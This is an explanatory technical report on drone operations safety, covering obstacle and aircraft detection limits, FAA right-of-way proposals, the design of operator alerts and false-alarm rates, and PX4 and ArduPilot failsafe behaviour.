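If two cameras are 10 cm apart and have a focal length of 600 pixels, an object 10 m away shifts by six pixels between their images, and one 40 m away shifts by only 1.5. A half-pixel error therefore makes the distance estimate uncertain by about 0.8 m at 10 m and 13 m at 40 m. Cameras are light and cheap, but they need daylight and some visible texture, so they can miss a blank wall or a glass front.

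A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. It works in the dark and measures distance to within centimetres, but fog and heavy rain scatter the light. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog more easily. Its picture is coarser, so a small radar may detect something ahead without showing which side of it is clear.

Wires are difficult for cameras, lidar and radar to detect. A cable 2 cm thick, 50 m away, fills about a third of a pixel in a navigation camera with 1,280 pixels across a 70° view. If the cable runs parallel to the line between a pair of cameras, the software cannot tell which point in one image matches which in the other, because every part of the cable looks alike. Lidar beams 0.2° apart are 17 cm apart at that distance, so the cable can lie between them. Radio waves that strike a smooth wire at a slant mostly bounce away from the radar. The poles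 or pylons are much easier to detect, and software can infer that a wire probably runs between them.

Maps do not show cranes and other structures put up after the last survey. A tower crane also has a long arm that swings, made of open lattice with wires hanging from it. The tip of a 50 m arm that turns once in two minutes moves at 2.6 m/s, so a path that was clear when the drone set off may be blocked on the way back. A new survey or a notice from the building site gives more protection here than a better route calculation on old data.

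Speed decides whether onboard detection comes early enough. A drone that flies at speed v, needs a time t to detect and react, and brakes at a rate a, covers this distance before it stops:

s = vt + v²/2a

A drone flying at 15 m/s needs 30 m to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s². If its sensor can detect a wire only from 20 m away, the drone has to stay below about 12 m/s to stop in time. Waiting five seconds for an operator would add 75 m to the stopping distance at 15 m/s. The drone therefore has to stop or turn by itself when an obstacle appears at short range, and the operator mostly chooses the route and speed.

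Drones have the least room to stop on inspection flights. Part 108 would give special treatment to "shielded areas", which FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes as the space within 50 feet of power lines, railways, bridges and similar structures. Few crewed aircraft fly that close to a structure, but a drone in a shielded area is at most about 15 m from one. The drone in the example could stop within that distance only at 10 m/s or less.

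### Aircraft that broadcast their position and aircraft that do not

A drone closes in on another aircraft much faster than on a building, so it must detect the aircraft from much farther away. Detection is cooperative if the other aircraft broadcasts its position, and non-cooperative if the drone or a ground station must find it by radar, camera or microphone. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compares the methods in use.

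The main cooperative system is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its position by GPS and transmits it, together with its height and velocity, at least once a second. Anyone in range can pick up the signal with a receiver, called ADS-B In, on the drone or on the ground. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft from a few miles away. Air traffic radar, by comparison, updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 350 to 840 m.

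| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Aircraft that broadcast | No trace of silent aircraft; hills block the signal; depends on GPS |
| Cameras, on the drone or a tripod | Any visible aircraft | Clouds and darkness; confusion with birds |
| Microphones | Aircraft with audible engines or propellers | Wind and traffic noise; only a general direction |
| Ground radar | Aircraft that reflect its signal, by day and night | Short range; hard to move |

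Microphones also detect aircraft with a delay, because sound takes time to travel. Noise from an aircraft 2 km away takes almost six seconds to arrive, and at 60 m/s the aircraft moves 350 m in that time. Software can still recognise the type of aircraft, because different propellers produce different patterns of sound. One company has FAA approval for a combination of ADS-B In and microphones, and its drones steer away from other aircraft without waiting for the operator.

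By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, and GAO found that most of them relied on ADS-B In. The drone companies it interviewed considered this the most effective way to detect aircraft that broadcast their position. Pilots' associations wanted to add a second sensor, known as "ADS-B Plus", to detect aircraft that don't broadcast and to provide cover if GPS fails or is jammed. One drone company said that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous if it hits an aircraft. These opinions come from interviews with 25 organisations that GAO selected, and they don't measure how often each sensor misses an aircraft.

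Aircraft that do not broadcast their position by ADS-B are fairly common at the heights where drones fly. US rules require ADS-B Out mainly around large airports and at higher altitudes. Crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside that airspace can fly without it, gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power it, and the FAA lets some police and military flights switch it off. The FAA also prohibits most small drones from transmitting ADS-B because it fears that so many extra signals would saturate the frequency and endanger crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft therefore generally cannot use ADS-B to detect small drones, even when the drones use it to detect them.

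### Two alert levels and the time they leave

After a sensor detects an aircraft, detect-and-avoid software decides whether it is a threat. The software projects the flight paths of the drone and the other aircraft and checks whether they will stay "well clear", meaning separated by at least a set minimum. Monk, Rorie and colleagues describe this logic in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which covers a NASA simulation in which pilots supervised one, three or five large drones above northern California.

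Two of the system's alert levels require the pilot to act:

- A yellow corrective alert means that the pilot has to manoeuvre to stay well clear but has enough time to tell air traffic control first.
- A red warning alert means that the pilot has to manoeuvre at once and tell air traffic control afterwards.

The display also marks headings and altitudes with coloured bands on the same scale. Those in yellow would lead to a loss of well clear in 25 to 55 seconds, and those in red within 25 seconds. Steering into a band triggers the matching alert, while headings and altitudes in the gaps between bands are safe. If no gap remains, all the bands turn red, and the system shows the pilot how to get as much separation as possible at the closest point. A new sound plays each time the threat level rises.

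The software assumes that both aircraft will continue as they are, because it has no information about what either pilot intends. If a light aircraft flies past at a safe distance and then turns towards the drone, the first alert may already be a red warning. Monk and colleagues included this in their test by having two of the six planned conflicts in each run begin with a warning alert.

The simulated sensors had long ranges, 15 nautical miles for ADS-B and 8 for radar. A small drone often has to manage with much less. If an aircraft and a drone approach head-on at 70 m/s and the drone detects the aircraft at 2 km, the time to collision is

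2,000 m ÷ 70 m/s ≈ 29 s

The drone stops being well clear before that. The NASA system's definition of well clear combines horizontal and vertical distance with a measure of time, but a fixed radius of 600 m is enough to show the effect. The aircraft reaches that radius after travelling 1,400 m, which takes 20 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

| Detection distance | Time to collision | Time to loss of well clear | First alert on the NASA scale |
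|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 7 s | Already lost | None in time |
| 2 km | 29 s | 20 s | Warning |
| 4.5 km | 64 s | 56 s | Corrective, almost at once |
| 8 nautical miles (14.8 km) | 212 s | 203 s | Corrective, after a wait of about two and a half minutes |

With detection at 2 km, the corrective stage never occurs. If detection, the alert and the command each take one second and the manoeuvre takes five, the operator has 12 of the 20 seconds left to respond, about the average time pilots in the simulation took with a single aircraft. Half of all responses could then come too late to stay well clear, although most would still prevent a collision. Doubling the detection distance to 4 km would give the operator 41 seconds, a much larger gain than a better display or faster link could provide.

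### Who must give way to a silent aircraft

Small drones in the United States currently have to give way to all other aircraft. The FAA's proposal of August 2025 would partly reverse this for flights beyond visual line of sight. The agency summarises the change in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the proposal for comment. The drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless

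- the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out or another approved device,
- the encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports,
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- the drone is over a Category 5 area.

The drone would also have to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. A crop duster working over farmland without ADS-B would therefore have to give way to a drone that might be unable to detect it.

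The change is meant to help drones detect crewed aircraft so that they can avoid them. Sensors that can detect aircraft without transmitters are heavy and expensive, and many commenters on the proposal doubted that their value had been proven. A transmitter in the crewed aircraft would let drones detect it without these sensors, and pilots who carry one would keep right of way over drones. The FAA intends to define requirements for a cheap portable device that works without an onboard electrical system. In 2022, an FAA advisory committee recommended a similar rule, under which aircraft without such equipment would yield to drones.

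Pilots of low-flying aircraft object that they can't give way to a drone they can't see. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) argues that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude. Geometry supports the worry about visibility. A drone one metre across at a distance of 500 m looks as wide as a pencil 3.5 m away, and a pilot flying at 60 m/s covers that distance in about eight seconds, while also watching the ground and the wires. Other commenters told the FAA that priority rules which change from one area to the next would cause confusion. Some held that drones, as the newcomers, should bear more of the burden of fitting in.

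One pilots' association also raised privacy concerns, telling GAO that its members fear the authorities could use ADS-B to enforce noise rules against them. The FAA pointed out to GAO that the committee's version did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and security flights that are allowed to switch it off. The FAA's own proposal has the same problem wherever none of the four exceptions covers such a flight.

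The objection about visibility matters more for safety, because a right-of-way rule prevents a collision only if the party that must yield detects the other in time. Requiring all low-flying aircraft to broadcast their position would remove most of the problem. The FAA had considered this for flights below 500 feet but rejected it because of the cost and burden. Many commenters still favoured such a requirement, especially if portable devices were allowed.

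Government tests in 2024 found that the signal from those devices is weakened by their position in the cockpit, their orientation and the aircraft's structure, and that the losses multiply, GAO reports. If each of the three halved the signal's power, only an eighth would remain. In January 2026 the FAA asked the public whether a device should notify the pilot when it stops working. Without such a notice, a pilot could count on having priority over a drone that no longer receives the device's signal. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb.

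Even a requirement to broadcast would leave communication one-way, since drones could receive ADS-B signals but still not transmit them. The FAA wants all airspace users to share their positions electronically by about 2035, which will require a new two-way technology. GAO found in February 2026 that the FAA had not set out the steps to reach this goal. The FAA's roadmap shows work on detect and avoid continuing until 2030 but lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the new rule and the waivers. GAO recommended that the agency assign roles, estimate costs and set technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Department officials had already told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, although most of the waivers depend on it.

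## How alerts are designed, and when operators miss them

Detecting an event helps only if the operator learns of it in time. The ground control station can raise an alert, or it can just show a value, such as wind speed, which the operator has to look up and judge. At Docklands, the wind reading raised no alert. An alert has to get the attention of an operator who is looking at something else and show how urgent the event is.

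### From detection to attention

Designers usually start by ranking events according to how soon the operator must act. In *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, Williams (2019) tested a ranking that adds a lower, preventive level to the corrective and warning alerts described earlier.

| Level | Colour | Spoken message | What the pilot should do | Time to loss of well clear |
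|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Yellow | "Traffic, monitor" | Watch the other aircraft | No loss expected |
| Corrective | Yellow | "Traffic, avoid" | Call air traffic control, then manoeuvre | 55 s |
| Warning | Red | "Traffic, maneuver now", twice | Manoeuvre at once, then call | 25 s |

A similar list of alerts from NASA has two silent lower levels, one for aircraft that would matter only if the drone changed course and one for all others within sensor range. Most detected aircraft therefore never interrupt the pilot.

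Williams, a researcher at the FAA, had 32 pilots of crewed aircraft each fly a large simulated drone on a 45-minute firefighting mission. Searching for burning trees and photographing them kept the pilots busy. They met five other aircraft. Only two of these required a manoeuvre, and Williams switched off the alert sound for one of the two. Half of the pilots had a box in their main field of view that repeated the alert as text. Half had a traffic display that marked the headings and altitudes to avoid.

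Pilots lost well clear in 66% of the silent encounters and 28% of those with sound. The pilot never noticed the alert in five of the 64 encounters, all of them silent and without the box. The box helped most when there was no sound. Among pilots whose display marked what to avoid, six of eight lost well clear in the silent encounter without the box, compared with one of eight with it. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a coloured symbol on a side screen was not enough to alert a busy pilot reliably.

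Suggesting an action also helped. Pilots lost well-clear separation from other aircraft in 31% of encounters when the display marked the headings and altitudes to avoid, and in 62.5% when it showed only the traffic. Scores for how deeply the other aircraft intruded did not clearly differ between the two displays.

When Williams asked 23 of the pilots to identify the alert symbols afterwards, 21 recognised the red one, but nine thought the two yellow ones were the same alert. More than half of all the pilots believed that a preventive alert meant an eventual loss of separation, although each had just received three that did not lead to a loss.

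Williams, Mofle and Choi later examined whether the preventive alert should be yellow. Their FAA report, *Evaluating the Preventive Alert Function for UAS Detect and Avoid Systems*, describes a simulation with 32 participants that compared the usual yellow caution with an advisory, a lower-ranked alert for events that require no action. Pilots who received the advisory were less likely to notice the traffic before a higher alert followed, but they stayed well clear just as often and manoeuvred just as quickly. The researchers call these data preliminary and leave open whether pilots find the yellow version a nuisance.

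Many systems let the operator acknowledge an alert, usually with a click. This can stop the sound and mark the alert as seen, but it doesn't prove that the operator has understood the problem or acted on it. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a version of DroneResponse in which the operator can acknowledge a drone's decision, suspend it or change the settings behind it.

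An escalating alert becomes more insistent if the event continues or new evidence confirms it. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes alerts that escalate on new evidence in a simulated search with six drones. A drone with a doubtful sighting sends an alert with a time limit and keeps scanning the spot. If a closer look raises the software's confidence, the alert moves up a level and the drone waits for the operator. Otherwise the drone drops the sighting and flies on, so a busy operator can safely ignore many doubtful sightings.

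### A staged alert for wildlife drones

*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) gives a full design for an alert that escalates with time. The system helps operators film zebras, giraffes and wild horses without frightening them. Vision software classifies the behaviour of each visible animal and calculates the share with raised heads, a sign of vigilance. The operator sets a threshold for this share between 0.1 and 0.9. Kline and colleagues used 0.3 in their analysis but suggest about 0.5 for herds used to people and 0.2 for others.

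The alert has four stages:

1. Below half the threshold, the indicator is green.
2. Between half the threshold and the full value, it turns yellow without a sound.
3. Once the share has exceeded the threshold in three consecutive video frames, it turns red and a single chime sounds.
4. If the share stays above the threshold for more than 10 seconds, a prompt flashes on the screen.

For a herd of eight and a threshold of 0.3, the indicator stays green when one animal raises its head, turns yellow when two do and turns red when three do. The operator then decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

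The three-frame rule prevents a single misread frame from triggering a chime. It takes only a tenth of a second on a computer fast enough to analyse all 30 frames per second. A slower computer analyses every 40th frame, or one every 1.3 seconds, so the same rule adds almost three seconds to the detection time.

Kline and colleagues tested the alerts on recordings of seven missions, not on people. In the four missions where the animals fled, the share of raised heads first crossed the threshold 22 to 91 seconds before they ran, 51 seconds on average. Assuming that an operator would intervene within five seconds, the team estimated that disturbance would fall from 14 seconds per mission under manual piloting to one second.

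That estimate assumes that the operator notices the chime and that pausing the drone calms the animals, but recordings can't show whether either is true. In the shortest case, an operator who missed the chime and reacted five seconds after the flashing prompt would have had about seven seconds left.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The share of alerts that are real, which is the precision of the detection software, depends on how often the software raises false alarms and misses events, and also on how rare the events are. Let p be the share of checks in which the event is present, h the share of events that the software detects, and f the share of event-free checks that still produce an alert. Then

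share of alerts that are real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an event is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the software detects 95% of events but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it detects 95 of the 100 events and raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or 4.5%, are real.

Even software that sounds very accurate can produce mostly false alarms, because far more of its checks happen when nothing is wrong than when something is. If the software checks each drone once a minute, an operator with ten drones gets about 12 false alarms an hour and a real alert roughly every 105 minutes.

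The next table shows the trade-offs of moving the threshold. The middle row repeats the example, and the other two use assumed rates for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Events detected | False-alarm rate | Misses per 100,000 checks | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
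| High | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 | 29% |

Even with the high threshold, most alerts are false and the system misses a fifth of events. Better evidence helps more than a higher threshold. If two sensors with the same error rates had to agree before an alert, and their errors were independent, 69% of alerts would be real and the system would still detect 90% of events. Consecutive frames from one camera are a poor substitute for a second sensor because their errors are seldom independent.

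Designers generally prefer a low threshold because a missed collision does far more harm than an unnecessary alert. At the middle threshold, the software produces 21 false alarms for every event it detects. Accepting that many to prevent an accident seems reasonable if the operator answers later alerts as promptly as the first.

It also assumes that the operator has time for all of them. Barr and colleagues simulated missions based on the recorded behaviour of eight real operators and changed the detection thresholds halfway through. Raising the thresholds led to the most targets found for five of the operators, leaving them unchanged was best for the other three, and lowering them was best for none.

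False alarms take up less of the operator's time when the event is common. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes drones that search an area for an incident such as a wildfire or an oil spill. The drones sent back a median of 37 images per mission, and the median share that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. At 57%, an operator who receives 37 images still has to reject about 16.

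### What false alarms and misses do to operators

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens tested how operators adapt to imperfect alerts. In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. Dixon and Wickens distinguish compliance, which means acting promptly when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means attending to other work while it is silent. Participants handled system failures worse when the alerts gave false alarms, which suggests lower compliance. They performed worse on the other tasks when the alerts missed failures, which suggests lower reliance.

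Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots doing similar work. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. The other two had alerts that were 60% reliable, with mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. All four groups detected every failure in quiet periods, but they differed widely when the pilots were busy inspecting a target.

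| Alerts | Failures detected when busy | Average response time when busy | Share of quiet time spent looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 19% |

Busy pilots whose alerts gave false alarms or missed failures detected fewer failures than pilots with no alerts. Pilots used to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, versus 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts. They then spent about seven extra seconds checking whether the failure was real. Pilots used to misses looked immediately when an alert sounded, but they also watched the gauges more in quiet periods and found fewer targets on the ground. The difference in targets found could be due to chance, because each group had only about ten pilots.

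In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group received 40 real alerts and 32 false ones, and accepted 93% of the real alerts and 35% of the false ones. Even when no alert was sounding, this group steered worse than students with perfect alerts, presumably because they also no longer trusted the absence of an alert to mean that all was well. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses.

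That conclusion may not hold for every drone. In the group with misses, the students themselves caught 95% of the failures that triggered no alert, because the gauge was in front of them. An operator whose drone fails to detect a cable or a silent aircraft often has nothing else to check, so the hazard can go unnoticed until the collision.

More than half of the alerts in these experiments were real, compared with 5% in the worked example, so the effect on compliance could be larger in that example.

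### Alert floods and alert fatigue

Even correct alerts can overwhelm an operator if they arrive together. Suppose a storm front reaches ten drones, and each sends three alerts, about wind, battery and route. If the operator needs eight seconds for each alert, they won't get to the last of the 30 for almost four minutes. A single message that ten drones are in strong wind would take far less time.

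Barr and colleagues ran a preliminary test with the drones' alerts in one tab and advice from a software assistant in another. Operators felt pressure to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice. The team therefore combined alerts and advice in one list and gave them different colours.

In the main experiment, the assistant ranked actions and showed operators the top three. With this help, operators found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area, while their reported workload hardly changed. Better ranking of alerts can explain only part of the gain, because the assistant also recommended changes to the drones' height, speed and detection thresholds. Operators made these changes three times as often when they had the assistant.

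Alert fatigue occurs when an operator who receives frequent alerts gradually stops reacting to them. It differs from the inattention that comes with long, quiet shifts. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *Building Safer Drone Operations*, write that FAA-funded research by ASSURE has identified alert fatigue as a distinct risk on busy drone routes, but they don't name the study. The summary of ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, a review of about 100 papers, doesn't mention alert fatigue, but it stresses how little research exists on one person controlling several drones across the phases of a flight.

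The evidence for alert fatigue in drone operators is therefore mostly indirect. The experiments with false alarms show that people can lose trust in an alert within a single session. They can't show what happens after months of work, when operators may grow more indifferent or learn which alerts matter.

Ley and Carnaroli report that newer ground control stations hold back low-priority messages when the operator is busy. This may make operators slower to notice problems, since pilots in the study of preventive alerts noticed traffic later when they had the less prominent version. *UAV-SwarmAgent* proposes ranking reports by score and grouping neighbouring images into one report, which would shorten the list without hiding a whole event.

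### Explaining what the drone has decided

A drone may slow down or leave its route for a good reason that the operator cannot see. An explanation can help the operator judge the decision, but it also gives them more to read. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of simulated searches, and 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The team then shortened the explanations so that the map showed only the event (such as mist) and the response (such as flying lower and slower) next to each drone. A box with camera images and further detail appeared only if the software's confidence was low.

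In the main study, 78 online workers without drone experience each watched one of five recordings, each about 90 seconds long. Seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording stopped after a drone had explained its behaviour, and the viewers then described what was happening.

When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both events with brief explanations and 48% with detailed ones. There were about 16 workers per recording, so the difference is two or three people. The experts' results also favour brief explanations, as six of the seven understood both events with them. Viewers also had trouble checking the reports. When there was one event, more than 80% looked at the video or wanted to, but when there were two, only about 20% checked both drones' videos.

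Viewers often accepted a drone's mistakes. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Online workers described 23% of the situation correctly, compared with 62.5% in a recording where a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed a person was there.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision despite evidence against it. Their study cannot establish this because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. The false sighting may also have been harder to judge than the mist. Ten comments on the false-sighting recording mentioned difficulty recognising objects in the video, compared with one on the mist recording.

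They recommend including at most four pieces of information in an explanation, with priority for uncertain decisions that could endanger the mission. They also want operators to see the evidence, such as the camera image, and not just a confidence score. A drone can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. In the recording with brief explanations, one drone reported mist that was not there, and the software kept the detailed box hidden because its confidence was high. Only two experts noticed the error.

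The viewers could not question or command the drones, so the study measured understanding but not intervention. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. It compares conversational and dashboard explanations of alerts about cyberattacks on drones, and records each operator's judgement before and after the explanation. This distinguishes operators who correct a mistake after good advice from those who abandon a correct judgement after bad advice. An explanation that only made operators more agreeable would increase both.

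### Alerts that operators notice and override

Some operators notice and understand an alert but carry on anyway. In one example from Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, the operator overrode alerts and kept flying with less than 5% of the battery left. In another, the operator had turned off obstacle avoidance in a complex environment. Skydio gives no figures for how often this happens.

Continuing to fly at 5% battery leaves almost no margin. The drone in the earlier headwind example would have 75 seconds of power left and need 60 seconds to land. Battery estimates can also be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, so the true charge might already be too low for a controlled landing.

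Operators can have reasons for taking such a risk. Skydio attributes some errors to stressful missions but accepts that other missions may justify flying in riskier conditions, and leaves that judgement to the operator. In the US Navy's example of the sailor overboard, keeping the person in sight was worth the loss of the drone. An inspection crew with one photograph left to take may feel a similar temptation to keep flying but has a much weaker case for doing so.

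Past false alarms make it easier for an operator to override an alert. A low-battery alert caused by a brief sag in voltage clears when the motors slow down. An operator who has seen this many times may expect the next alert to clear too. With the error rates in the worked example, an operator who dismissed every alert would be right 95% of the time but would ignore every real event the software detected.

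Operators can also put other duties ahead of an alert. In Williams's simulation, 41 encounters reached the red warning level, at which pilots had been told to manoeuvre first and then call air traffic control. In 37 of them, the pilots called first, although a large majority stated the rule correctly in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may already have been on the radio about the earlier yellow alert when it turned red, and pilots of crewed aircraft are used to asking before they leave an assigned route. Williams recommends training pilots to manoeuvre immediately at a red warning, even in the middle of a call.

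## What the drone does by itself when something goes wrong

If the operator misses an alert or responds too late, the outcome depends on the drone's failsafes. The company chooses most of them before take-off, when nobody knows what will go wrong or where. Landing immediately is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a street, so the company has to consider what each failsafe needs to work and when it would make things worse.

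### From a warning to stopped motors

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions by increasing severity: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors and terminate the flight. Flight termination shuts down the flight controls and can release a parachute.

A warning alone does not change the flight. It works only if the command link is working and an operator notices it. It is a weak choice when the battery is low, because the drone may keep flying away from home until someone responds.

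A drone holds position by hovering, or by circling if it has wings. It needs a position estimate and motors strong enough to resist the wind. Holding gives the operator time to think and people below time to walk away, but it drains the battery. For the drone with the 1,500-second battery in the earlier headwind example, each minute of hovering uses 4% of a full charge. Holding can also keep the drone in the path of an approaching aircraft.

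Return to launch needs a global position, a stored home position, enough charge and a clear path. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, the drone normally climbs to 60 m before it flies home, unless it is already higher. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* gives a default of 15 m, which is lower than many trees. But the drone meets stronger wind at the higher setting. By the one-seventh rule, a headwind of 8 m/s at 15 m becomes almost 10 m/s at 60 m. A drone with an airspeed of 12 m/s would need nearly 15 minutes to cover 2 km at 60 m, compared with just over eight minutes at 15 m.

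A nearer landing site saves energy. Companies can store such sites, called rally points, before the flight. By default, PX4 sends a multirotor drone to the home position or a rally point, whichever is closest. Under another setting, the drone returns home and diverts to the closest rally point only if the battery will not last.

In wind, though, the nearest landing site may not be the quickest to reach. If a drone with an airspeed of 12 m/s is 2 km from home against a headwind of 8 m/s, and a rally point is 3 km downwind, it would take 500 seconds to get home but only 150 to reach the rally point. Even the setting that checks the battery would send it home, because PX4 diverts only to a rally point that is closer than home. The landing site must also still be free, since a car park that was empty at take-off may be full an hour later.

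Landing in place needs no route and little battery charge, but the drone comes down on whatever is below it. PX4 can land using a local position estimate, which tracks the drone's movement and may not need GPS. If that estimate also fails, the drone descends and drifts with the wind. A descent from 60 m at 1.5 m/s takes 40 seconds, during which an 8 m/s wind can move the drone up to 320 m.

A parachute works without a position fix or working motors, but it needs height to open, and the propellers have to stop so that they don't catch the lines. Suppose it opens after a fall of 20 m and then lowers the drone at 5 m/s. From 60 m, the rest of the descent takes eight seconds, and the same wind carries the drone 64 m. Below 20 m, the parachute wouldn't open in time. In PX4, the flight termination setting can release a parachute, but "disarm" only stops the motors.

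Stopping the motors is right when the drone is on the ground or its propellers are about to injure someone. It can also be the least bad choice if a drone that no longer obeys commands is heading for an airport. PX4's kill switch lets the operator restart the motors within five seconds of stopping them, but a drone would fall about 120 m in that time, ignoring air resistance.

If a motor fails, the drone may no longer be able to carry out some of these responses. The development version of PX4 can keep a six-rotor drone under control after one motor fails by stopping or reversing the opposite motor, which restores control over the direction the drone faces.

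### Suitable responses to each event

For a multirotor drone on an ordinary delivery or inspection flight, the following order makes sense.

| Event | First response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong wind | Return early, at the lowest safe height | Divert downwind, or land at a clear site |
| People below | Stop descending and hold | Divert to another clear site |
| Aircraft approaching | Fly a pre-programmed avoidance manoeuvre | Descend and hold low, or land if the ground is clear |
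| Low battery | Return while the charge is sufficient | Land at the nearest clear site within reach |
| Lost link | Hold briefly, or continue on a route that the company has checked | Return by a clear route; land if the position fix fails |

When another aircraft approaches, PX4's standard failsafes can warn the operator, hold position, return, land or terminate the flight, but they can't move the drone aside. They respond only to aircraft whose position the drone receives by radio. PX4's guide lists no trigger for people below the drone, so other software or the operator has to check for them.

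### How PX4 chooses an action

A failsafe starts when a condition crosses its trigger. PX4's *Parameter Reference* for version 1.17 gives these defaults, which manufacturers and companies can change:

| Condition | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low battery | 15%, 7% and 5% of charge | Warning |
| Strong wind | No limit set | None |
| Lost ground control station | 10 seconds without contact | None |
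| Lost handheld controller | 0.5 seconds without a signal | Return |

With these defaults, a drone that loses contact with its ground control station takes no special action, and one with a nearly empty battery only sends warnings.

For most failsafes, the drone then holds position for five seconds before it acts. The company can set this pause to anything from zero to 25 seconds. During the pause, the operator can override the failsafe by selecting another flight mode, but moving the control sticks has no effect. Five seconds gives the operator little time, since busy student pilots in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues took 4.8 seconds on average to respond even when their alerts were perfect.

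After the pause, PX4 checks whether the chosen action is possible. If the drone cannot return because it has lost its global position, it lands instead, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. *Failsafe Priority Framework*, a contributor's draft change to the software, adds an alert for such a switch. It states that operators previously received no notice when a return turned into a landing.

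If several conditions trigger responses at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. For example, if losing contact with the controller triggers a return and losing contact with the ground control station triggers a landing, the drone lands when it loses both. This ranking is fixed regardless of the surroundings, so the drone lands even if there is a crowd below and the route home is clear.

A failsafe may end when its cause disappears, depending on its type and how far it has progressed. If a fault in satellite positioning clears during the pause, the drone resumes its mission. Once a return or landing has begun, it continues even if the fault clears. A distance-aware return also continues if the battery estimate improves on the way, which prevents the drone from repeatedly turning round as the estimate fluctuates.

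ArduPilot's *Failsafe* describes a simpler rule for the other open-source autopilot. After a battery or lost-link failsafe changes the flight mode, the drone stays in the new mode until the pilot changes it. If the pilot cancels a battery failsafe, ArduPilot does not trigger it again unless the company has set a second, lower battery level. An inspection crew that cancels a return to take one more photograph may therefore get no second automatic return.

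### Lost links and geofences

A command link often drops for a moment, for example when the drone passes behind a building. A short timeout makes the drone return needlessly, while a long one lets it fly on without supervision. With PX4's ten-second timeout, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 150 m before the failsafe begins.

Companies can also program a drone to respond in stages. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the mission software reacts after 20 seconds without a signal and the autopilot's own failsafe reacts after 60. The mission software therefore has 40 seconds to recover the link or adjust the mission before the autopilot takes over.

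ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* can make a drone return, land, stop in the air or continue an automatic mission when it loses contact with the ground control station. Continuing may be safest for a survey of empty fields, but a drone about to release a parcel should continue only if it can check for people by itself.

PX4 can also send the drone home along its planned mission, which avoids obstacles the planner already knew about. But this type of return does not steer around geofences. PX4 also cannot estimate how long it will take, so the distance-aware battery return never triggers while such a mission is loaded. A company that chooses both settings as precautions can therefore lose the battery protection.

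A geofence can trigger a warning, hold, return, landing or termination, but only after the drone has crossed it. The development version of PX4 therefore adds an inner boundary where the drone can hold, and reserves termination for the outer one. The gap between them has to be at least the braking distance, which is 22.5 m for the earlier example of a drone flying at 15 m/s. Reaction time, a tailwind and position errors increase the gap needed.

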